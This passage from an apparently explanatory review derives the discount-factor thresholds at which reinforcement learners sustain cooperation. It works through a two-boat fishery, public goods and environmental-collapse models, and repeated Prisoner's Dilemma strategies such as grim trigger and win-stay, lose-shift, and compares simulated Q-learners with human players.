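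If this explanation is right, actor-critic learners with starting probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 are so close to even odds that they first move towards mutual defection, and they leave it only when it stops being stable. That would explain why they began to change just above a discount factor of 5/8, even though taking turns was already self-enforcing at half that value.

When exploration is included, the equations for SARSA learners at γ = 0.45 and β = 5 have a resting point near perfect turn-taking. There, agents cooperate about 85% of the time on their turn in state 1 and 98% in state 2. Their average reward is about 4.7 per step, which fits the paper's "almost 5". SARSA learners may have reached this point from both starts because exploration kept them from settling into mutual defection. If one agent occasionally cooperates in state 2, the other has more reason to cooperate in state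 1 to reach state 2.

Barfuss and colleagues partly attribute the differences between learners to forgetting, the pull towards choosing all actions equally often. Forgetting explains why actor-critic learners, which don't have it, took turns perfectly, but not why Q-learners cooperated less than SARSA learners, because both have the same forgetting term.

The remaining difference is that Q-learning values the next state by its best action, ignoring the reward lost to future exploration. This slightly overestimates the value of the state in which an agent is exploited, and so weakens the incentive to leave it. But near perfect turn-taking at γ = 0.45, this should change cooperation by only one or two percentage points. That seems too small to explain why the Q-learners' rewards were so clearly below 5.

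### Why an even start showed no threshold

When both agents started with probabilities of exactly 0.5, Barfuss and colleagues found no critical discount factor for any of the learners. The probability of cooperating rose only gradually, at values of γ close to 1, and the agents never came close to taking turns.

This follows from the symmetry of the game. The two agents have the same payoffs, learning rule and settings, and they start with the same behaviour. In the noise-free equations, they get the same expected rewards and make the same update each time, so their behaviour stays identical. Taking turns requires one agent to cooperate in a state where the other defects, and two agents that always have the same probabilities can't learn to do that.

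Identical agents that randomise can still act differently on a given step, but they earn less than they would by taking turns. If both cooperate with probability x in state 2, each averages 1 + 8x − 5x² there, which is at most 4.2. In state 1, they can average at most 3.8. So no pair of identical agents can average 5, whatever their discount factor.

Mutual defection stops being self-enforcing at γ = 5/8, but this doesn't necessarily produce a visible change in behavior. Cooperating in state 2 starts to pay there only if the other agent defects in that state, so when identical agents both start cooperating, each weakens the other's incentive to do so. Two cooperators in state 2 make matching moves and probably stay there, and each could have earned more by defecting. Without exploration, the agents can settle into cooperating in state 2 about 3% of the time at γ = 0.8, rising to only about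 6% as γ approaches 1.

Starting the probabilities of cooperation at 0.51 and 0.49 breaks the symmetry. Agent 1 is slightly more likely to cooperate in state 1, and agent 2 in state 2. In state 2, agent 1 therefore exploits agent 2 slightly more often than agent 2 exploits agent 1, which makes the state more valuable to agent 1 and less valuable to agent 2. This gives agent 2 more reason to cooperate in state 2 and move on, and gives agent 1 less. If γ is high enough, this difference in behaviour grows until the agents take turns. Swapping their starting probabilities would swap their roles.

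Barfuss and colleagues also calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two nearly identical starting points move apart. For agents that started at exactly 0.5, it was positive at just those discount factors where the other start led to taking turns, so any small difference between the agents would have grown. The researchers suggest that a positive exponent could be a sign that a better-paid outcome exists elsewhere.

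In practice, the balance would be hard to keep. Ordinary learners get different random rewards and make different random choices, so their behaviour starts to differ almost immediately. Small differences in their learning rates or discount factors would have a similar effect. The threshold is therefore missing mostly because the agents learned without noise and had the same settings. Barfuss and colleagues left noisy learners and agents with different settings to later work, so their experiment doesn't show how often noise would lead a pair to take turns or how long that would take.

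### A second game, with mutual cooperation

The first game rewards taking turns, so Barfuss and colleagues added a second to test whether their learners could also solve a cooperation problem. The second game is another two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, adapted from earlier research on how cooperation evolves in stochastic games. Each state on its own favours defection.

Barfuss and colleagues ran SARSA learners in the full game, and also in each state separately as an ordinary repeated game. The agents started with a probability of 0.5 for each action, the learning rate was 0.016, and β was 250. Cooperation appeared only in the full game, and only when γ was high enough. They report similar results for Q-learning and actor-critic learning, but again give no critical value in the text.

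Agents cooperated in the full game but not when its states were played separately, which suggests that farsightedness alone does not make them cooperate. In the separate games, γ affects only the amount of exploration.

The high β keeps the effect of exploration small. Suppose defecting always pays 1 more than cooperating in a one-state game. With γ = 0.9, SARSA learners would still cooperate about 38% of the time at β = 5, but less than once in a billion rounds at β = 250. Cooperation at a high discount factor in the full game is therefore unlikely to be just exploration.

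Starting at exactly 0.5 didn't prevent cooperation in the second game, because two agents can both cooperate while behaving identically. This game is better evidence than the first that a high discount factor can lead learners to cooperate with each other, but Barfuss and colleagues give it only one short paragraph and one figure. They don't vary its starting point or β, so the results don't show how much the critical value depends on either.

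## The threshold when defection damages a shared environment

Barfuss and colleagues give no value for the threshold in their second game. Geng and colleagues derive exact formulas for the threshold in games where defection damages the environment. In their two-boat fishery, for example, steady restraint is stable when γ is above 1/3. The formulas come from a general stability test that also works for larger groups and for environments that recover slowly.

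### How the stability test works

To use the test, a researcher picks a policy that gives each agent one action in each state, such as always holding back. Solving the Bellman equations then gives the Q-value of every action, assuming that the agent takes it once and that everyone otherwise follows the policy. The policy passes if the action it prescribes has strictly the highest Q-value for every agent in every state. The researcher only needs to check single departures from the policy. If no single departure raises an agent's return, a series of them can't either, because the last one would itself lower the return.

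An ε-greedy agent's choices depend only on which action has the highest estimate. Small errors in the agents' Q-tables therefore don't change anyone's behaviour, and each agent learns as if its surroundings were fixed. An error in the value of the next state is multiplied by γ when it enters the current estimate. Since γ is below 1, the errors shrink and the estimates return to their correct values. If the learning rate is small, the batch size affects only how fast this happens.

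Actor-critic learners change their action probabilities gradually, so they need a different argument, which leads to the same comparison. Close to the policy being tested, the probability of any other action grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to the difference between its Q-value and that of the policy's own action. If the other actions all have lower Q-values, their probabilities shrink to zero. This proof again assumes that the critic learns much faster than the actor.

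The two kinds of learner have the same thresholds only when exploration is rare. An actor-critic learner's stable policy contains no exploration, whereas ε-greedy agents keep making random moves, which affect everyone's rewards. Geng and colleagues proved that a policy that passes the test without exploration also passes it when ε is small enough. They also proved that ε-greedy learners can't settle on a policy if some other action is strictly better. The proofs don't cover softmax Q-learning or SARSA, in which any change in the estimates changes behaviour.

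Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if rare mutants can't invade it. Their test compares the overall payoffs of whole strategies, while the learning test compares single actions, even in states that the policy never reaches. For example, two boats that always hold back and make no random moves would never see a depleted bay, but their policy passes the learning test only if holding back is still the better choice there.

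### The two-boat fishery

As before, holding back lowers a boat's payoff by c = 1 and raises the other boat's by b_A = 5 in the rich bay or b_B = 2 in the depleted one. The bay is rich next season only if both boats hold back. Geng and colleagues take this type of game from *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018), which studied populations in which strategies with higher payoffs spread.

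Suppose both boats hold back in both states. A boat that overfishes once saves c now, but finds the bay depleted next season and receives b_B instead of b_A. Both boats then hold back again, and the bay is rich the season after. The damage lasts one season, so holding back is better when γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or

γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

With benefits of 5 and 2, the threshold is 1/3. The Q-values on either side of it, without the factor 1 − γ, are:

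| Action | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich bay: hold back** | 5.33 | 8.0 |
| **Rich bay: overfish** | 5.58 | 7.5 |
| **Depleted bay: hold back** | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| **Depleted bay: overfish** | 2.58 | 4.5 |

The gap in value between the two actions is the same in both states, because the choice changes the immediate reward by the same amount and has the same effect on next season. At γ = 0.5 the gap is 0.5. The proof guarantees that the boats will return to restraint if every estimate is off by less than 0.25, which is half the gap. This guaranteed margin shrinks to zero as γ falls towards 1/3, so just above the threshold even a small disturbance might end cooperation.

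The threshold depends on the difference between the two benefits. If a depleted bay still gave a benefit of 4.5, overfishing would lower next season's benefit by only 0.5, and no discount factor could make up for the cost of 1. In this game, a resource is easier to protect when overfishing damages it more.

The boats could also hold back only while the bay is rich, and overfish once it is depleted. One act of overfishing then ends cooperation for good, because neither boat ever helps the bay recover. The offender gets b_A once and nothing afterwards, while a boat that holds back gets b_A − c every season. Holding back in the rich bay is better when (b_A − c)/(1 − γ) > b_A, which simplifies to

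γ > c/b_A

This threshold is only 1/5 because losing the rich bay forever is a much heavier penalty than losing it for one season. In the depleted bay, a boat that holds back alone gives up 1 and changes nothing, so overfishing is better there.

Both formulas are special cases of the earlier break-even formula, γ = c/(pΔ + λc). Restraint fully determines the next state, so p = 1. If the boats always hold back, Δ = b_A − b_B and none of the advantage lasts beyond a season, so λ = 0. If they hold back only in the rich bay, Δ = b_A − c and the whole advantage persists, so λ = 1.

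### What exploration changes

With ε-greedy choice, a boat that means to hold back does so with probability 1 − ε/2. The other boat's random moves weaken the case for restraint in two ways. The bay may be depleted next season whatever the first boat does, and a rich bay is worth less if the other boat then overfishes. Full cooperation therefore requires

γ > c/[(b_A − b_B)(1 − ε/2)²]

At ε = 0.1 the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.37. Above ε ≈ 0.85, no discount factor is enough.

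| Policy of both boats | Stable when exploration is very rare | Stable at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Always hold back** | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.37 |
| **Hold back only in the rich bay** | γ > 0.20 | 0.23 < γ < 0.88 |
| **Always overfish** | every γ | every γ |

The upper limit of 0.88 arises because a depleted bay can now recover by accident. When one boat holds back there, there is a 5% chance that the other does too, through a random move. If the discount factor is high enough, that chance of recovery outweighs what the boat loses by holding back, so it abandons the policy.

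Holding back only in the rich bay has a low threshold, but it earns the boats very little if they sometimes move at random. At ε = 0.1, the bay would be rich only 2.5% of the time, because recovery needs two random moves in the same season, and each boat would average about 0.14 per season. If the boats always meant to hold back, the bay would be rich 90% of the time and each would average about 3.5. The higher threshold, c/(b_A − b_B), is therefore more useful for real learners.

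Mutual overfishing is stable at any discount factor when exploration is rare. One boat can't restore the bay alone, and it would earn no more from a rich bay while the other boat kept overfishing. With these payoffs, more exploration doesn't change this, because even if both boats act completely at random, a boat that holds back gives up 1 now and gains at most 0.75 later.

Geng and colleagues simulated this game with ε-greedy Q-learners at γ = 0.999. The agents started with Q-values that favoured defection in both states, updated in batches of 64 interactions with a learning rate of 0.1, and explored less as ε fell from 1 to 0.01. Over 100 runs, they consistently learned to hold back in both states. They must therefore have left a stable outcome, which Geng and colleagues attribute to noise from learning in small batches.

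The simulations used only one discount factor, far above 1/3, so they don't test where the threshold is. Runs at 0.3 and 0.4 would have been more informative. But the formulas help explain which kind of cooperation the agents reached. At ε = 0.01, holding back only in the rich bay is unstable above γ ≈ 0.985. At γ = 0.999, the only stable policies in which both boats behave alike are full cooperation and mutual overfishing.

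### Larger groups

Geng and colleagues apply the same test to a public goods game, in which each of k agents can pay c into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by a synergy factor r and divides it equally among all k agents. An agent that pays c gets back only rc/k from its contribution, so it loses money on that contribution whenever k is larger than r.

The synergy factor is r_A in a rich state and r_B in a poor one. The probability of moving from rich to poor equals the share of agents who defect, and the group returns to the rich state only if everyone contributes.

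Suppose everyone else always contributes. In the rich state, an agent that defects saves c(1 − r_A/k). It has a 1/k chance of causing a collapse, which would cost it c(r_A − r_B) at the next step. Contributing is better when γ(r_A − r_B)/k > 1 − r_A/k, or

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

In the poor state, the same agent saves c(1 − r_B/k) by defecting, but its defection is certain to prevent recovery. Contributing is better there when γ(r_A − r_B) > 1 − r_B/k. Geng and colleagues' rule also requires γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1, which ensures that this inequality holds for groups of any size.

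In their simulations, the synergy factors were 2.8 and 1.2, which gives these thresholds:

| Group size | Needed in the rich state | Needed in the poor state | Full cooperation is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | γ > 0.125 | γ > 0.375 | above 0.375 |
| 4 | γ > 0.75 | γ > 0.44 | above 0.75 |
| 5 | γ > 1.375 | γ > 0.475 | never |

The side condition requires γ to be at least 0.625, which is stricter than necessary for a group of three. The paper's supplementary material gives the exact condition for smaller discount factors. For a group of three, the poor state determines the threshold, and the main rule alone gives a value that is too low.

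In groups of five or more, full cooperation is unstable at every discount factor because each defector adds too little to the risk. Agents can instead follow a policy of contributing only in the rich state. Without exploration, this policy is stable when γ > (k − r_A)/(k − 1), a threshold of 0.55 for five agents and 0.98 for a hundred. But the policy is fragile, because a collapsed environment recovers only if every agent contributes by accident in the same step. With five agents and ε = 0.01, that would happen about three times in a trillion steps.

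Slower recovery can make larger groups stable. If unanimous contributions restore the rich state with probability q_r instead of certainty, the rule becomes

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)/(1 − γ + γq_r)

At γ = 0.99, full cooperation is stable in groups of up to 4 if recovery is immediate, and in groups of up to 17 if recovery has a 10% chance per step. Slower recovery makes a collapse last longer, which gives each agent more reason to avoid one. At γ = 0.9, the limit is 4 in both cases. An agent in the poor state must keep giving up reward for a recovery that may be many steps away, and in a group of five it does better by defecting.

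The simulations placed 105 agents in a network of overlapping groups, again with γ = 0.999. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as group size increased. This fits the rule but isn't a strict test of it, because universal defection is stable at every group size and some of the larger groups may have failed to cooperate because they never left that state. Agents that belonged to fewer groups learned to cooperate sooner, although the rule doesn't include the number of groups per agent.

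### A model of environmental collapse

In the fishery and the public goods game, recovery depends on cooperation. Other damage heals at a rate that doesn't depend on cooperation, if it heals at all, so people can only try to prevent it. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues proposed a model of such damage, motivated by climate change, in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). They combined an analysis of the game's equilibria with equations for actor-critic learning, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020).

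The model has a prosperous state and a degraded state. In the prosperous state, N agents play a public goods game, and the probability of collapse is q_c times the share of agents who defect. In the degraded state, regardless of what the agents do, each receives a negative reward m, the collapse impact, and the environment recovers with probability q_r per step. Agents also receive m instead of their usual payoffs in the step when the environment collapses and in the step when it recovers.

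*Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives example values for two agents. Contributing costs 5, the synergy factor is 1.2, and m is −5. In a prosperous step without a collapse, each agent gets 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, it gets −2 and the other gets 3. The probability of collapse is 0.1 with one defector and 0.2 with two, and recovery takes 100 steps on average.

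The break-even formula gives the thresholds for this example. Suppose the other agent cooperates. Defecting yields 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, an average of 2.2, while cooperating yields 1, so the immediate loss from cooperating is 1.2. Cooperation lowers the chance of collapse by 0.1, the prosperous state gives a reward 6 higher per step than the degraded one, and 99% of this advantage remains after each step.

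If the other agent always defects, the immediate loss is 1.3. The prosperous state is then worth only 4 more per step, and less of the advantage remains because the environment will probably collapse soon anyway.

| Other agent | Immediate loss | Fall in chance of collapse | Extra payoff in prosperous state | Fraction remaining per step | Cooperating pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 1.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.99 | γ ≈ 0.67 |
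| **Defects** | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.79 | γ ≈ 0.91 |

Below a discount factor of 0.67, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, which is the usual tragedy of the commons. Between 0.67 and 0.91, each agent does best by matching the other, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Above 0.91, each agent does better by cooperating even if the other defects, which is the "comedy" of the paper's title.

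The two-boat fishery has no such upper range, and mutual overfishing is always stable there when exploration is rare. Two boats that both overfish gain nothing from a rich bay, so neither has a reason to help restore it. In the collapse model, the degraded state hurts defectors too, and a single cooperator can make it less likely. An agent with a high enough discount factor will therefore cooperate to delay the collapse even if nobody else does.

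Because the two thresholds differ, the outcome can depend on past conditions. If γ slowly rose from a low value while the agents kept learning and exploring a little, they would keep defecting until γ reached about 0.91. If γ then slowly fell, they would keep cooperating until it reached about 0.67. This dependence is called hysteresis, and Barfuss lists it, along with abrupt transitions, among the phenomena that equations for learning agents can produce.

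Geng and colleagues found a similar trap in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma where behaviour in the degraded state affects neither rewards nor recovery. The environment could sustain cooperation once it was established, but a disturbance could cause the agents to defect, and without exploration they might keep defecting.

### When caring about the future is not enough

The thresholds in the collapse model depend heavily on how bad a collapse is, how long it lasts and how many agents share the environment. The next table varies one of these at a time and keeps the other values from the two-agent example.

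| Setting | Mutual cooperation is stable above | Mutual defection is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Original example** | 0.67 | below 0.91 |
| **Mild collapse, m = −1** | 0.90 | at every γ |
| **Severe collapse, m = −10** | 0.39 | below 0.56 |
| **Recovery in 10 steps on average** | 0.71 | below 0.99 |
| **Recovery in 2 steps on average** | never | at every γ |
| **Three agents** | 0.86 | at every γ |
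| **Ten agents** | 0.98 | at every γ |

A severe collapse lowers both thresholds. If m is −17 or lower, mutual cooperation is stable even at γ = 0, because the impact reaches the agents in the same step as the collapse. If m is above about −3.7, mutual defection is stable at every discount factor. Agents with γ close to 1 can still sustain cooperation, but if they start out defecting, none of them gains by switching to cooperation alone.

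Recovery time matters because it limits the total loss from a collapse. For an agent with γ close to 1, one defection against a cooperator has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 6 per step for an average of 1/q_r steps. If recovery takes 100 steps, the expected future loss is about 60, far more than the immediate gain of 1.2. If recovery takes two steps, the expected loss is at most 1.2, so no discount factor below 1 can sustain cooperation. Slowing recovery beyond 100 steps hardly lowers the threshold, because an agent with γ near 0.67 gives almost no weight to rewards that far away.

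In a larger group, each agent has less influence on the probability of collapse but gives up the same amount by contributing. With the example's other values, mutual cooperation is stable for up to 3 agents at γ = 0.9 and up to 13 at γ = 0.99. The limit rises to 25 as γ approaches 1, so agents in a larger group would defect at any discount factor.

Larger groups can cooperate if a collapse is worse for everyone in them. In a very large group at γ = 0.9, the loss that each agent suffers per step must grow by about 2.7 for every agent added. The general expression for this amount is

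5(1 − γ + γq_r)/[q_c(1 + γq_r)]

where 5 is the cost of contributing. The synergy factor doesn't appear in it. In a very large group, an agent gets back almost none of its own contribution, so making contributions more productive barely changes its incentive to contribute. A severe collapse still gives it a reason to cooperate.

These results assume that the agents learn accurate values for both states. An agent that has rarely or never seen a collapse may underestimate the loss and defect even when γ is above the threshold. The model also gives every agent the same discount factor and collapse impact. If these differ, the agents with the lowest γ or the least to lose from a collapse will be the first to defect.

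*Natural Tipping Dynamics As Catalysts of Human Cooperation* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2026), a later work by some of the same researchers, treats natural tipping as a possible catalyst for cooperation. An exercise for a lecture course, *Ex | Dynamic Interactions*, removes the short-term game, so the agents affect each other only through their shared environment. A dilemma can still arise if a risky action gives each agent a higher reward now but makes a shared collapse more likely, because each agent gets the whole benefit of its own risk and bears only part of the damage.

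### Evolution in changing games

Evolutionary researchers have asked the same question about populations in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) notes that most of the standard work assumes a fixed environment. Newer models use stochastic games, where the environment can change.

*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019) derives a simple rule for populations on a network. Cooperation succeeds if

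b/c > k − k′

where k is the number of neighbours each individual has, and k′ measures the effect of changes in the game. If the game never changes, k′ is 0, and the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed the number of neighbours. The threshold can be much lower if mutual cooperation leads to a more profitable game and any other behaviour leads to a less profitable one.

Even a slight difference between the games can have a large effect. Suppose the cost of cooperating is 1 and each individual has 100 neighbours, so that cooperation in an unchanging game would need a benefit above 100. A difference of a few units between the games is small compared with 100 but comparable to the cost of 1, so it can affect the decision to cooperate. The fishery formula similarly compares the cost with the difference between the two benefits, not with the benefits themselves.

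The evolutionary rule has no discount factor. Strategies spread according to payoffs already received, so a strategy that preserves a profitable game can succeed even if no individual values the future. A reinforcement learner, however, has to attribute later rewards to its earlier action, and γ limits how strongly it can do so. A result about evolution therefore may not hold for learning agents, even in the same game.

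Cooperation in the network model can also survive mutation and random changes of strategy, which play a role similar to exploration. More recent evolutionary studies add punishment, unequal players and more complex population structures, and *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) cites several of them.

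## The threshold when agents respond to past behaviour

In the fishery, overfishing hurts a boat later even if the other boat never reacts, because it depletes the bay. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are the same in every round, so a defector loses later only if the other player responds. Agents that remember the last round can respond to a defection. The discount factor they need for stable cooperation depends on how long they punish a defector and how much the punishment lowers the defector's payoff.

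### The last round as a state

With one round of memory, the state is CC, CD, DC or DD, where the first letter is the agent's own last move and the second is the other player's. A policy without randomness picks one action for each state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. These six matter most here:

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | D | D | D | D |
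| **Always cooperate** | C | C | C | C |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C | D | C | D |
| **Grim trigger** | C | D | D | D |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | C | D | D | C |
| **Win-shift, lose-shift** | D | D | D | C |

All four states have the same payoffs, so their values can differ only if the other player behaves differently in them. If the other player always cooperates, the states are all worth the same, and an agent loses nothing later by defecting. Unconditional cooperation is therefore unstable at every discount factor. In the two-boat fishery, it was stable above 1/3 because a rich bay is worth more than a depleted one even if the other boat behaves the same way in both.

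### Grim trigger and the folk theorem

Two players who use grim trigger cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect forever. If neither explores, a player that keeps cooperating gets R in every round, which adds up to

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round:

T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, and solving for γ gives

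γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the donation game, T − R = c and T − P = b, so the condition is γ ≥ c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25. The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the formula because a player deciding whether to defect first doesn't get S either way.

The threat of permanent defection is credible because, after one defection, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and the best reply is to defect too. It is also the harshest possible threat, since a player can always get at least P per round by defecting. So below the threshold, no strategy can keep two self-interested players cooperating in every round, however much of the past they remember.

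The folk theorem extends this result to other patterns of play. Players can reach many pairs of average payoffs by combining the game's outcomes over time. For any such pair that gives each player more than P, some equilibrium of the repeated game produces those payoffs if the discount factor is close enough to 1. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round, for an average of 3 each. In another, they both cooperate in one round out of 20 and defect in the rest, for an average of about 1.1 each, and anyone who breaks the pattern triggers permanent defection.

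The theorem guarantees that patient players have cooperative equilibria, but it doesn't predict which of these they will reach, or whether they will settle on mutual defection instead. It also doesn't describe how agents learn, and some of its equilibria require more memory than a simple Q-learner has. Schaefer (2022) notes in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that laboratory experiments since 1978 have cast doubt on how well the theorem predicts human cooperation.

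### Which strategies learners can keep

Geng and colleagues applied their stability test to the repeated donation game, with two agents that use the same strategy and remember one round. When exploration is very rare, only three strategies can pass:

| Strategy of both agents | Stable when exploration is very rare |
|---|---|
| **Always defect** | every γ |
| **Grim trigger** | γ > c/b |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | γ > c/(b − c) |
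| **Tit-for-tat** | never |
| **Always cooperate** | never |

Tit-for-tat is unstable because punishing doesn't benefit the agent. Suppose the other player copies the agent's last move. Cooperating then lowers the agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, regardless of what happened in the previous round. If γb > c, the agent does best to cooperate in all four states, even when the other player has just defected and tit-for-tat requires it to defect. If γb < c, it does best to defect in all four.

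With γ above c/b, mutual tit-for-tat can turn into mutual defection in three steps. One agent switches to always cooperating, the other then does best by always defecting, and the first then does best by defecting too. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, call this kind of sequence a strict best reply path. They designed forms of Q-learning for games in which such a path leads from every combination of policies to an equilibrium, and proved that the learners converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. The equilibrium need not be a good one, as the path to mutual defection shows.

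Win-stay, lose-shift avoids the problem with tit-for-tat because both players take part in the punishment. If one player defects, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both cooperate again. The defector gains c at first and loses b − c one round later, which gives the condition γ(b − c) > c.

Both thresholds follow from the earlier break-even formula, γ = c/(pΔ + λc), with p = 1 and Δ = b − c. The loss lasts one round under win-stay, lose-shift (λ = 0) and forever under grim trigger (λ = 1).

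With general payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if γ > (T − R)/(R − P). For the standard payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Defecting gains 2, and the one round of punishment takes away only 2, which is worth less after discounting. In the donation game, the strategy can be stable only if b is more than twice c. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma if γ is high enough, because its punishment never ends.

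### Why grim trigger also has an upper limit

With exploration, the exact conditions for grim trigger are

2c/[b(1 − ε)(2 − ε)] < γ < 2c/[(1 − ε)(bε + 2c)]

and the condition for win-stay, lose-shift is

γ > c/[(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)]

For b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, grim trigger is stable between 2/6.84 ≈ 0.29 and 2/2.16 ≈ 0.93. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable above 1/2.34 ≈ 0.43. Other exploration rates give:

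| Exploration rate | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Very rare** | γ > 0.25 | γ > 0.33 |
| **ε = 0.01** | 0.25 < γ < 0.99 | γ > 0.34 |
| **ε = 0.1** | 0.29 < γ < 0.93 | γ > 0.43 |
| **ε = 0.3** | 0.42 < γ < 0.89 | γ > 0.79 |

As in the fishery, exploration raises the lower limits. It also creates an upper limit by giving agents a way out of the punishment. At ε = 0.1, once cooperation has broken down, each agent means to defect, but exploration makes it cooperate in 5% of rounds. If the other agent deliberately cooperates in one of those rounds, both return to CC and resume cooperating.

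In CC, the partner cooperates 95% of the time instead of 5%, which is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per round. Subtracting the agent's own cost of 1 leaves an advantage of 2.6. If the agent keeps cooperating, 95% of this advantage survives each round, so the expected gain from trying to restart cooperation is

0.05γ × 2.6/(1 − 0.95γ)

The gain from trying to restart cooperation is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 1.27 at γ = 0.95. It equals the loss of 1 from the attempt when γ ≈ 0.93. Above that value, an agent does better by trying to restart cooperation than by continuing the punishment, so it abandons grim trigger.

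Grim trigger, like holding back only in the rich bay, produces little cooperation when agents explore, even between its limits. At ε = 0.1, two agents using it would each cooperate in about 7% of rounds, mostly by accident. Two agents using win-stay, lose-shift usually recover from a mistake in two rounds, and each would cooperate in about 86% of rounds. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is therefore more useful, although it's higher.

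In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners that began by defecting switched to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger isn't stable at that discount factor with the final exploration rate of 0.01. Like the fishery simulations, these used a single value of γ, so they can't show where the threshold is.

Agents can still learn tit-for-tat when they choose between strategies instead of individual moves. In another simulation by Geng and colleagues, actor-critic learners chose among 100 strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. The population first moved to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more generous version that cooperates after about a quarter of the partner's defections. After that, it cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and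 a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. The agents compared strategies by their long-run average payoffs, so this route to cooperation has no discount threshold.

### Reputation

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can respond to how a partner treated others. Geng and colleagues model a population in which random pairs play the donation game and each agent has a good or bad reputation. An agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

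Under the simplest rule, image scoring, an agent that cooperates gets a good reputation and one that defects gets a bad one. Suppose everyone else helps only partners who seem good. An agent that defects saves c, but its next partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and withholds b. The agent can restore its reputation by cooperating once, so the loss lasts one encounter. Cooperating is better when γqb > c, or

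γq > c/b

With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25 if agents always see reputations (q = 1) and 0.5 if they see them half the time (q = 0.5). If they see reputations a quarter of the time or less, no discount factor is high enough. In simulations with 100 agents, b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9, agents that started out defecting learned to help partners with good reputations. The discount factor was 0.999, well above the threshold of 0.22 for those settings.

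These agents, however, had to defect against partners they saw as bad and could choose only how to treat the others. If they had been free to choose how to treat bad partners too, the strategy would have had the same weakness as tit-for-tat. Refusing to help a bad partner damages an agent's own reputation under image scoring, so an agent with γq > c/b would do better by helping everyone.

More elaborate norms solve this by treating some defections as justified. Eight combinations of norm and strategy, which researchers call the leading eight, let a good agent refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation. Geng and colleagues showed that all eight are stable when γ > c/b, provided that agents always see reputations and rarely explore.

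This threshold is lower than the one for win-stay, lose-shift, although both punishments last one round. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the offender also defects during the punishment, so it loses only b − c. An agent with a bad reputation has to keep cooperating to restore it, giving up c and getting nothing back, so it loses the full b.

### What Q-learners and people did

The theoretical thresholds are only a rough guide to how much learners cooperate. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2024) studied Q-learners and people in twelve versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The versions combined three rewards for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95), and all used T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.72 for R = 32, 0.40 for R = 40 and 0.08 for R = 48.

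They also calculated a stricter threshold, based on risk dominance. Suppose a player thinks the other is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect. Starting with cooperation then pays off on average if

γ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S)

This gives 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three rewards. The sucker's payoff matters here because the player may cooperate with a defector in the first round.

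The results below come from the revised version, *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory trained until neither had changed its policy for 100 million rounds or until they had played a billion rounds in total. Exploration faded out during training. The researchers then fixed the policies and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds for 1,000 pairs in each setting. The "low exploration" learners tried each action in each state at random about 20 times on average, and the "high exploration" learners about 1,000 times.

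The human data came partly from earlier experiments and partly from new sessions with 240 participants. For people, the discount factor was the probability that the game would continue after each round. The table gives average cooperation rates in percent:

| Players | R | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learners, low exploration** | 32 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 38 |
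| | 40 | 0 | 0.4 | 39 | 55 |
| | 48 | 3 | 31 | 66 | 60 |
| **Q-learners, high exploration** | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 85 |
| | 48 | 0 | 27 | 81 | 91 |
| **People** | 32 | 8 | 19 | 36 | 52 |
| | 40 | 21 | 60 | 80 | 83 |
| | 48 | 45 | 68 | 89 | 88 |

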